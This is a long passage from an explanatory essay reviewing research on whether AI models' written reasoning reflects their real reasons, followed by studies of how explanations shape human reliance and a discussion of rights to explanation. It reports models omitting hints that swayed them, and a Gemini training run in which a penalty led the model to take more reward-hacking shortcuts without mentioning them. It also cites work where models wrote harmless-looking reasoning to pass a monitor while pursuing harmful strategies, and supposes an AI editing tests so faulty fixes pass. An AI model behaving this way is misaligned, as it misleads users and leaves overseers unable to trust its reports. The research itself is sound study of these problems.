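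One reason to expect a language model's justifications to differ from its actual reasons is that the model does many calculations at once, while its written reasoning is a single sequence of steps. Barez and colleagues describe a study by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Part of the model used something like a memorised table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, while other parts calculated. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one.

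### Planting a hint

In the standard test, researchers plant a reason for a model to choose a particular answer, then check whether its justification mentions that reason. Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they arranged multiple-choice examples so that the right option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position for new questions, and their accuracy across a set of tasks fell by as much as 36 percent. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' written reasoning never mentioned the position and instead contained detailed arguments for whichever option they had picked.

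Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Their unfaithful reasoning traces tended to be longer than their faithful ones, which is a problem because people are more confident in answers with longer justifications. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while evidently using one.

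The largest recent version is by Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, who tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 questions with four options each. The procedure was:

1. The model answers the question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a wrong option, which Young picked at random.
3. If the model switches to that option, the hint counts as having influenced it.
4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, reads the reasoning trace and judges whether it openly relies on the hint.

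faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose traces acknowledge the hint ÷ all influenced answers

The overall rate was 69.7 percent, ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not reliably more faithful. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. The last column below comes from a second method, which searched each trace for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to three other AI judges.

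| What the hint said | Answers influenced | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data label lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
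| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor. A phrase search counts any trace that mentions the professor's belief, whereas Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. A trace can mention the professor's view and then give other reasons for choosing the same option, as people do when they don't want to seem deferential. Whether that counts as admitting the influence depends partly on how "admitting" is defined.

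Studies differ too much to give one figure for how often models state their real reasons. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39 percent of the time in the Anthropic study, 59 percent in a study by Chua and Evans that Barez and colleagues cite, and 74.8 percent in Young's. Young suggests three possible reasons for his higher figure: more explicit hints, changes to the model, and a more lenient judge.

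The model may also have failed to mention some hints because they didn't affect its answer. Besides the five hints in the table, Young tried moving the wrong option to the top of the list, and about 3 percent of answers switched to it. If roughly that many answers would switch without any real influence, they could account for more than a quarter of the switches in the cases involving an earlier conversation, where only 11 percent of answers switched.

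Every hint pointed to a wrong option, so apart from errors in the answer key, the 7,161 answers whose traces acknowledged the hint and the 3,115 whose traces didn't were all wrong. Acknowledging a bad reason doesn't improve the answer, but it lets a reader see what went wrong. The opposite case, a right answer whose trace omits the hint behind it, may be more common in ordinary use. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. If other models behave like this, tests that use only misleading hints overestimate how faithful models' traces are when their answers are right.

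Young also searched the traces and the final answers separately for hint-related words. These words appeared in about 87.5 percent of the traces but only 28.6 percent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young concludes that models suppress what they have recognised. That is a strong reading, because the models were asked to select one option and were not asked what had influenced them. But when an answer leaves out the hint, a user who sees only that answer can't tell that the model noticed it, whether the model suppressed the hint or just kept its answer short.

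### Opposite answers with equally tidy reasons

Planted hints are artificial, and a model might disclose ordinary influences more often. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. It tests models on pairs of questions that reverse a comparison, such as whether one thing is larger than another and then whether the second is larger than the first.

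Suppose a model says yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, then says yes again when the rivers are swapped, giving a tidy rationale each time. If the rivers differ in length, one answer must be right, but the rationale for it is as doubtful as the other. A belief about the rivers' lengths would have led the model to say yes to one question and no to the other, whereas a tendency to say yes to questions of that kind would explain both answers, and neither rationale mentions it. Such contradictions occurred in only a minority of question pairs, and random variation could account for some of them, but a model that repeatedly contradicts itself this way is probably not answering for the reasons it gives.

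Arcuschin and colleagues also found models that corrected their mistakes without saying so. For example, a model might calculate a triangle's long side as 16, then use the correct length of 13 in the next step and reach the right perimeter. Following the written steps would give a different answer, so the model must have reached its answer another way. A careful reader can at least notice this kind of unfaithfulness, because the steps contradict each other.

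### Answers formed before the reasoning

If a model settles on an answer before it starts to write, its reasoning trace may be a post-hoc justification. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for evidence of this in five small models from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families. The models answered yes-or-no questions on four subjects. For each subject, the researchers recorded each model's internal activity just before it began to reason. They subtracted the average activity before "no" answers from the average before "yes" answers, then used the difference to predict the model's answers to 500 new questions.

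The scores below, averaged over the five models, show how often this measure would correctly order a pair of questions, one that the model went on to answer yes and one that it answered no. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Task | Prediction score | Gain in accuracy from written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 0.996 | 1.2 points |
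| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 0.910 | 9.4 points |
| Does this conclusion follow logically? | 0.748 | 9.7 points |

Answers were almost perfectly predictable on the two tasks where written reasoning barely helped. Cox and colleagues infer that, on the logic task, the models worked out more of the answer while writing. But predictability was only roughly related to how much reasoning helped. Reasoning helped about as much on the sport task as on the logic task, and the model that gained the most on the logic task, 24 points, also had the most predictable answers there.

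An early answer doesn't prove that the reasons given afterward are false. A football fan knows at once that a sentence about Lionel Messi shooting a free throw is odd, and she gives her real reason when she then explains that he is a footballer. The next experiment, in which the researchers added the "yes" pattern to a model's activity while it was writing, is more troubling. The model had originally stated a fact and correctly called a sentence implausible, but with the pattern added it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. In other cases the steered models stated true facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Equally large changes in random directions flipped fewer answers.

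So a model can invent facts to fit an answer fixed by something else. However, the researchers intervened on the model as it wrote each word, so they may have distorted its reasoning directly as well as through the answer. The same technique seldom flipped a reasoning model's answers.

The written reasoning also had some influence on the answers. When Cox and colleagues replaced it with dots, no more than 20 percent of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models mostly didn't need it to reach an answer. But when the researchers replaced it with flawed reasoning for the opposite answer, more than half of each model's answers about anachronisms changed.

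### Changing the prompt to find the cause

An explanation of why a model did something implies a prediction about what the model would do without the supposed cause. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) use such predictions in *Would This Change Your Answer?* to test explanations of behaviour that nobody planted.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, that returns random whole numbers. Despite the names, the function doesn't treat its inputs as a maximum and a minimum. Given 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma described the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the inputs were renamed *a* and *b*, with the arithmetic unchanged, the mistake appeared in only one of 30. If Gemma had blamed its arithmetic, this result would have been strong evidence against that explanation. If it had said that the names misled it, it would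 have been close to the real reason, though its answer would still have been wrong.

The researchers automated the process with an AI investigator, which looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses to real users' requests, then makes 5 to 15 changes to the prompt to find the cause. One model had turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the request contained the phrase "hooked on being accepted". When the investigator changed "hooked on" to "love", the story stayed funny.

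In these cases the investigator supplies the explanation, but investigators can also use the experiments to grade a model's account of itself. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model its own response and asked whether a particular edit would have changed it. The right answer was yes if the edit had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15. Training on such questions made models better at predicting their own behaviour, even on new kinds of prompt. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words had mixed results.

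*Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies a similar idea to individual justifications by comparing the concepts in a question that most affect a model's answer with the concepts the model's explanation mentions. It finds that plausible explanations can leave out influential concepts.

These methods are a useful check on hint tests, which may overrate a model that has learned to admit one type of influence. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method from Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 points with planted hints but only 2 points on a more general set of questions. Reading a model's internal activity can't simply replace the model's own account, either. Three tools for doing so did not help an AI predictor judge which edits would matter any better than it could from the conversation alone. The tools often picked up both the cause and the behaviour, but they almost never indicated that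 the cause led to the behaviour.

### What happened when training penalised admissions

Companies could try to make reasoning traces more trustworthy by training models to write better ones, but this can backfire. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the task properly, and accidentally let the penalty apply to the model's written reasoning.

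Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

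If the 26 percent increase applies to the shortcuts themselves, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 126 by the end. It mentioned 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126, so the number it took silently rose from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the shortcuts it mentioned would have thought the model was behaving slightly better, and someone who counted suspicious words would have thought it was behaving much better.

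Google found that mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty could not apply to the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the change. This was a small run that was not part of any released model's training, and the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts. But other researchers have seen the same effect. Barez and colleagues describe work by Baker and colleagues in which models rewarded for passing a check of their reasoning learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while carrying out harmful strategies.

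Training a model on how its reasons look can therefore make them a poor guide to its conduct. Training on people's approval can make wrong answers sound right, and in this case a penalty made bad behaviour look innocent. Nobody at Google was trying to hide anything. It is often easier for a model to stop writing that it will cheat than to stop cheating, so a penalty that seems like a sensible way to discourage cheating can leave the cheating in place. Dragan and Popa cite this episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

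### Can incomplete reasoning still be informative?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, thinks many people have drawn too pessimistic a conclusion from the hint tests. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) accepts that nobody should take a reasoning trace at face value, and examines whether traces contain enough information for developers to monitor their models. METR suggests thinking of a trace as a scratchpad for work the model can't do without writing it out, rather than as an account of how it reached its answer.

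A model can follow the hint "a professor believes the answer is A" without writing anything down, so its trace may easily leave the hint out. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) summarises tests in which METR gave models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, its trace almost always contained enough for an automatic monitor to detect that use, because the model couldn't leave out the clue without leaving out reasoning it needed.

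The results from Cox and colleagues fit this account reasonably well, since answers were hardest to predict in advance on the logic task. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) adds that part of the apparent unfaithfulness in hint tests is only incompleteness. If a professor's opinion and a fact about chemistry both swayed a model, but it mentions only the chemistry, it has given a real reason and omitted another. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay replying to the early studies, argues that Turpin and colleagues refuted a naive picture in which a question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer.

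This is a good defence of monitoring, because a trace that omits many small influences can still be very useful to a developer who wants to know whether a model is planning something complicated and harmful. It helps the loan applicant less, because a model can favour certain postcodes without writing out its reasoning, and an account that mentions her income but not her postcode leaves out the influence that matters to her. A monitor can also read the whole trace, while she may see only the final answer, where Young found far fewer admissions.

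### Whether readers can tell

Even specialists often treat a model's written reasoning as a record of how it works. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on models that reason in steps. They found that 21.7 percent of the papers had a method or safety argument that relied on the reasoning as an account of what the model was doing. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did.

*Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary readers notice false reasons. Its 99 participants imagined they were reporters using AI assistants to write headlines. Some suggested headlines came with no justification. Others came with the model's usual account of its reasoning, written before or after the headline, or with an account that the researchers had told the model to make false. Writing a headline has no single right answer, so participants could not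 dismiss a false reason just because it supported a wrong answer.

When participants rated each response separately, their trust did not differ significantly between the types (p = .60) and averaged close to 4 out of 5 for each, including those with false justifications. When they ranked the responses side by side, they put the false justifications below the ordinary ones. Chatbots usually show one reply at a time, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that people are poor at catching deception in a single reply, though they may recognise a misleading one when they can compare it with others.

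The equal ratings are weaker evidence than they look. Participants gave similar ratings to responses with no justification, so the five-point scale may have been too coarse to detect a difference. The researchers also had no evidence that the "genuine" justifications, which were the model's own accounts, were faithful.

The rankings don't show that people can detect unfaithfulness either. Participants couldn't see the model's workings, so they must have been reacting to something in the text. A model told to invent a false reason for a headline may well produce an odd one, and participants said that irrelevant information made them trust a response less. A false reason as sensible as the real one, like the low income that the bank's AI cited in place of a postcode, would have given them no such clue.

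## When to show a justification, and in what form

A company can seldom promise that its system's justifications give the real reasons for its answers, or that users will check them, but it still has to decide what to show beside an answer. It can show a justification every time, only when the user asks for one, only after the user has made a decision, or only in doubtful cases. It can also drop justifications or replace them with something else.

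### Every time, or on request

Most chatbots justify nearly everything, which often makes people slightly more accurate, as long as the system is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of data. Since the explanations did little to help people spot wrong advice, a less accurate system would probably have produced a smaller gain or none. *Engaging with AI* (2025), which compared several displays for high-stakes decisions, showed that people found detailed reasoning helpful but relied on the AI about as much as before.

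If a justification is shown only on request, readers who ask for one probably have a question in mind, and the others avoid being swayed by a paragraph they would only have skimmed. But most answers would then appear without one, since users in Biswas and Lin's logs questioned fewer than a third of checkable answers. Readers who didn't ask would also miss any contradiction that might have warned them.

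The closest experimental evidence is about withholding the AI's answer, which is a bigger step than withholding its reasons. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the AI would almost always get wrong.

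In one experiment, participants could press a button to see the AI's answer. In the next experiment, the answer appeared automatically. Participants with the button used it for 5.27 of the six questions on average. They declined to answer 2 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for those who saw the answer automatically, and were right 11 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent. These were separate experiments, so the small differences may mean nothing. A button can't protect people much if they press it almost every time, though they might press it less often if they already had the answer and the button revealed only the reasons.

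### Asking the user to judge first

The best-known attempt to make people think before they defer to an AI is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by the computer scientist Zana Buçinca and co-authors. They asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and was right for about three in four meals. In some versions of the task, people saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. In the "cognitive forcing" versions, they had to click to see the suggestion, wait for it, or make their own choice first.

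| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Think-first designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Would like to use the system often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trust in the AI's suggestions (1 to 5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |

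The think-first designs reduced overreliance by 16 points, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people without an AI. Accuracy across all meals hardly changed, so people using these designs must have made more mistakes when the AI was right. The averages imply that in those cases they found the right ingredient about 67 percent of the time, compared with about 72 percent for people given an immediate explanation. At those rates, thinking first increases correct decisions only if the AI is right less than about 79 percent of the time. With a more accurate system, it is worthwhile only if following wrong advice does more harm than ignoring right advice.

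On average, people in the study found the think-first designs significantly more complex, but their trust in the system and desire to use it did not differ significantly between designs. This is milder than the result the study is often remembered for, that people disliked the designs that protected them best. The pattern was clearer between individuals, as those who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong. A company that chose its design by customer satisfaction would therefore tend to choose a less protective one.

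Whether thinking first helps people also depends on what they see afterwards. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations that address the mistake a user is likely to make. In the experiment, 628 people had to choose the best exercise for fictional characters. A model trained on other people's choices predicted what a typical person would pick, and the explanation compared that prediction with the AI's suggestion. For a character who wanted to lose weight, the explanation might be that running is better than Pilates because running is cardiovascular exercise.

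Participants took a short test without AI before and after the main task. After adjustment for first-test scores, people who had practised without AI got 32 percent right on the second test, those who had seen ordinary explanations got 39 percent, and those whose explanations addressed the mistake they were likely to make got 47 percent. This learning is useful because people who know more about a subject can better judge the next answer.

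But the new explanations did not reduce overreliance, which was 58 percent with both kinds. The experiment was a hard test because, when the AI was wrong, it recommended the mistake people were most likely to make anyway and compared it with something even worse.

In another version, people chose first, and the AI then explained why its suggestion was better than their choice. Overreliance was 59 percent, and people felt less competent and less free to choose. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that explaining why someone's answer is worse may be persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of having them commit to it first. If so, an interface that asks for the user's judgement should not then argue against it. It could show the AI's answer and give the reasons only if the user asks.

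### Deciding, assisting or staying silent

Some cases may not need a person at all. The economists Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky propose a method for finding them. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, consider an AI that gives the probability *x* that a statement is true. They assume its probabilities are calibrated, so that 70 percent of the statements it rates at 0.7 are true. The method needs only one function:

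V(x) = how often people classify a statement correctly after learning that the AI's probability is x

If the AI decided alone, it would call a statement true when *x* was above one half and false otherwise, so it would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The AI should decide alone if this probability is higher than V(x), and a person should decide if it is lower.

To estimate V, the researchers had 1,501 Americans each judge 30 statements from a database based on Wikipedia, with a bonus for every correct judgement. The probabilities came from GPT-4o.

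| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | People who see the probability are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when it gave a probability between about 0.33 and 0.69. Outside that range, they would have done better to copy it. They overruled it too often, mainly because they were overconfident about their own information.

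The same function shows whether to hide the AI's opinion. Suppose half of a batch of statements have a probability of 0.24 and the other half 0.81. If people see these figures, they will be right about 76 percent of the time. If the company shows them only the average, about 0.53, they will be right about 63 percent of the time. Showing more is better whenever V curves upwards like this. Hiding could be better if a confident AI made people so careless that V sagged at the extremes. People did spend about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it was completely unsure, but this did little damage to their judgement.

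A second experiment, with 2,000 people, tested five policies.

| Who decides | What people learn from the AI | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People, always | Nothing | 68.9% |
| People, always | Its probability | 72.3% |
| People, always | One of three levels of probability | 72.5% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Nothing about individual statements | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Its probability | 74.9% |

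If people make every decision, hiding the AI's assessment lowers performance by more than three points. If the AI decides the cases it is confident about, hiding its assessment of the rest makes almost no difference, because its assessments contain little useful information when it is unsure.

Agarwal and colleagues showed people calibrated probabilities, which are informative by construction, so their results don't establish that hiding a written justification does as much harm. Their method also assumes that a message affects people only through the probability it conveys, whatever its wording. On the persuasion view, that assumption is false. A company could avoid the problem by measuring V with and without justifications and showing them only where they raise V.

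When an AI system's confidence is low, it is most likely to be wrong and people have the most to add. A persuasive justification for an answer with a 57 percent chance of being right could lead people to disregard the knowledge that made them worth consulting. Telling them instead that the system's confidence is low would invite their judgement without that risk.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) considers a different trigger, the user's trust. It hypothesizes that showing supporting explanations only when trust is low will stop people from rejecting good advice, without an equal rise in acceptance of bad advice. This makes sense if users' doubts are usually mistaken, but if users tend to doubt answers that are wrong, the explanations would tend to support wrong answers.

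The August 2026 version of Agarwal and colleagues' paper also estimates how accurate decisions would be with a much better model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, if people responded to its probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. Sol alone would be right 86.4 percent of the time. The best division of labour would give people 13.9 percent of the statements and raise accuracy only to 86.7 percent. If people saw Sol's probability and decided every case themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0 percent. On accuracy alone, a better system weakens the case for involving people in this task, but there may be other reasons to involve them, including duties to the people a decision affects.

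### Warnings, highlights and links

*Show me the evidence* divides remedies for overreliance into those that get users to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help users understand how reliable the system is. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested three easily implemented remedies on 400 people. Participants answered two law-school logic questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

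The comparison group saw an answer with a supporting explanation. A second group also saw a sentence reminding them to verify the information. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words the model had given a low probability, using red below about 37 percent and pink from there up to about 61 percent. The fourth group saw the explanation without its conclusion and had to work out which answer it supported. The table covers only the logic questions, and only cases where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's.

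| Shown to participants | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| The same with a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| The same with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Argument without the answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

The disclaimer was the only remedy that significantly improved discernment (p = .04). That is a surprisingly good result for one sentence, but it is based on two questions and is one of several comparisons. No remedy improved discernment on the jars. Each person also saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that regular users may learn to ignore it, as hospital staff learn to ignore alarms that are usually false.

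Highlighting improbable words mostly made people more reluctant to follow any advice. It reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 18 points and of right advice by 14. At those rates, it would lead to fewer good decisions with any system that is right more than about 56 percent of the time, though this threshold is rough because the fall for right advice was not statistically significant. One problem is that a word can be improbable when the claim is not in doubt. A model may split its probability between "big" and "large" when either word would state the same fact, or it may give a false date a high probability. People also rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful. Leaving out the answer slowed people down. Those with the jars spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt, as the comparison group did.

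A more ambitious alternative is to connect each claim to its evidence. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that splits a chatbot's answer about scientific papers into separate claims, matches them to claims in the papers, marks any that lack support, and shows what the answer left out. The paper compares this interface with ordinary source citations in a study where 26 NASA researchers had to improve AI-written texts about plans for exploring Mars.

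| | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (1 means no edits to the AI's text) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

The fall in trust was statistically significant (p = .015), but participants kept just as much of the AI's text. More than half of them mentioned lack of time. They had about 20 minutes per task, and the system was slow. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint."

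The measure of reliance may also have understated the benefit. It counts changed words, so a researcher who checked a paragraph and rightly left it alone would score the same as one who never read it. PaperTrail annotated the chatbot's answers rather than the draft participants were editing, so someone who had learned to distrust the chatbot still had to find the draft's faults alone. Even so, a display that makes people warier is not enough if they lack the time to act on that wariness.

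### Making mistakes costly

If people skip checking because it isn't worth the effort, another remedy is to give them more to gain or lose from their answers. In three of their experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues offered some participants 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and paid nothing for declining to answer. These are the results when participants could ask for the AI's answer and were reminded of the payments with every question.

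| | Declined to answer | Right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payments | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, payments | 41% | 27% |
| AI, no payments | 2% | 11% |
| AI, payments | 8% | 16% |

With money at stake, people consulted the AI on 4.53 questions instead of 5.27 and got more answers right. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without an AI. People with the AI got 76 percent of the questions wrong, compared with 32 percent for people without it. At 10 cents per answer, the average participant would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions with an AI and about 3 cents without one.

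The researchers had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payments on people's willingness to decline, but found no sign of this. They read the improvement as evidence that people can still use their own judgement and need a reason to do so. Larger stakes might achieve more. However, the AI in these experiments was almost always wrong, so it made sense to ignore it. If the AI were usually right, the same penalties might also lead people to reject correct answers. The AI also gave brief answers, so the experiments can't show whether payments would make people read a long justification more critically.

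### A triage nurse with two minutes

Suppose a nurse has two minutes to decide how urgently each patient needs a doctor. An AI suggests "urgent" or "can wait" based on the patient's record. Of every 100 patients it labels "can wait", five need a doctor urgently.

Reading a 100-word justification would take the nurse about 25 seconds, a fifth of her time. She could check some of the facts in it, such as the patient's pulse, but not whether the patient can safely wait, which may become clear only hours later. She can see things the record leaves out, such as grey skin or a hand pressed to the chest. Showing the justification first would be the worst choice here, because it would take up her time and encourage her to agree before she had considered these signs.

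She should record her own judgement first. If this changed her decisions as much as the think-first designs changed people's meal choices, her acceptance rate would fall by 16 percentage points for wrong suggestions and 5 percentage points for right ones. For every 100 patients the AI says can wait, she would catch 0.8 more who can't and rush about 4.8 more who could have waited. That is worthwhile if missing an urgent patient is more than about six times as bad as rushing someone needlessly, which it almost certainly is, even allowing for the delay to other patients.

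The screen could then show the AI's suggestion with one or two readings she can confirm at a glance, such as a pulse of 128. She wouldn't read a claim-by-claim display, and she would likely stop noticing a standard disclaimer that appeared dozens of times in a shift. Because missing an urgent patient is much worse than rushing one needlessly, the hospital could also let the AI raise a patient's urgency but never lower it. The AI's suggestions could then never lead her to downgrade a patient she had correctly marked as urgent, though more patients would be rushed needlessly.

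A trainee's first judgement would provide less protection, because she knows less. She might gain more from explanations that address her likely mistakes, but she should read them after the shift, when she has time to learn from them and no patient is waiting.

### A programmer who can run tests

Suppose a programmer asks an AI to fix a bug. Its fixes work 80 percent of the time, so the odds that this one works are 4 to 1 before she checks. Her tests take 20 seconds. Every working fix passes them, and so does one in ten faulty ones, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the odds to 40 to 1, a probability of about 98 percent. If a faulty fix would take up half an hour of her time later, testing saves her more than five minutes on average.

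A convincing paragraph is much weaker evidence than test results. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, when people called a one-sided justification helpful, the likelihood ratio was only about 1.03, which would raise the user's confidence from 80 percent to 80.5. The AI should therefore run the tests or prompt her to, show the result, and give its reasons only if she asks. It has little need to make her judge first, because the tests will catch most mistakes whether or not she was inclined to agree.

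This depends on the tests being independent of the AI. If the AI wrote them or could edit them, they might pass six in ten faulty fixes. A pass would then raise her confidence only to about 87 percent. She would have more reason to ask what the AI had changed. Its most useful reply would be to name the behaviour no test covers and offer a new test short enough for her to read.

Suppose instead that she has to approve an update to a live customer database and has no copy to test it on. Checking is difficult and a mistake may be permanent, so her position is closer to the nurse's than to her earlier one. Before reading the AI's reasons, she should write down which records she expects the update to change, then compare her list with the AI's.

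## What honesty, respect and the law require

The nurse and the programmer have to decide how far to rely on an AI, but other people never use the system and still have to live with its decisions. When a bank's AI recommends refusing a loan, the loan officer has to decide whether to follow the recommendation, and the applicant has to decide whether to challenge it. The same justification might make the officer too ready to agree but be the applicant's only chance to spot a mistake. Evidence that justifications mislead users therefore doesn't show that a company may withhold them from everyone. The bank could ask the officer to judge the application first and still send the applicant the reasons.

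### Well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures on BBC radio that people should aim for well-placed trust rather than simply more trust, since they do badly if they trust the untrustworthy or refuse to trust the trustworthy. To place trust well, they need information they can assess. O'Neill doubts that openness alone leads to well-placed trust, because organisations can mislead people with what they publish.

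By this standard, a justification can be faulty without containing a false statement. The hotel assistant quoted the three favourable reviews accurately, but the traveller couldn't assess them without knowing how the assistant had chosen them.

O'Neill's standard is less useful to the loan applicant than to the traveller. A traveller who doubts the assistant can ignore it and book another hotel. The bank will refuse the applicant whether or not she trusts its AI, so she needs a way to challenge the decision.

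### The right to explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people have a right to reasons when they can't avoid an institution with power over them. She bases this right on *informed self-advocacy*, the abilities people need in that situation. These are the abilities to influence the institution's rules, plan their lives around those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Josef K., in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, can do none of this because the authorities arrest and execute him without ever telling him the charge.

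Vredenburgh accepts that an important interest doesn't by itself create a right. The proposed protection must also be necessary, and its burden must be tolerable. One objection is that people need only evidence of unfair treatment, which is less burdensome to provide than an explanation. Vredenburgh replies with the case of Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder and was turned down for a series of low-skilled jobs. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people with the same evidence would not have known what the score meant or why an employer might think it relevant, so they would have needed to know the rule and the reasons for it.

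An explanation of this kind need not describe how the system reached a particular decision. Vredenburgh's example is an Australian program that checked for welfare overpayments by spreading people's annual income evenly across the year. Suppose a seasonal worker earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, then claims benefits in the second half, when she earns nothing. The program assigns her $1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so it wrongly counts $13,000 as earned while she was claiming benefits. Once she knows the rule, she can show the mistake with her payslips.

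The explanation has to be true and understandable. If a bank blames a refusal on an applicant's income when the real reason was her postcode, she may spend a year raising her income and then be refused again.

A reason that is true but selected from several is harder to judge. Suppose the bank's system gives up to 40 points for income, 30 for repayment history and 30 for postcode, and approves anyone who scores at least 60.

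| | Income | Repayment history | Postcode | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 25 | 30 | 0 | 55 | Refused |
| With a higher income | 31 | 30 | 0 | 61 | Approved |
| With her neighbour's postcode | 25 | 30 | 20 | 75 | Approved |

The bank tells the applicant, truthfully, that she would have got the loan with a higher income. This helps her plan, but it doesn't help her hold the bank to account, because she doesn't know that her postcode lost her 30 points and so can't object to it. The selected reason serves one of the interests that Vredenburgh wants to protect but undermines another. It may even discourage her from appealing, because low income sounds like a good reason to refuse a loan.

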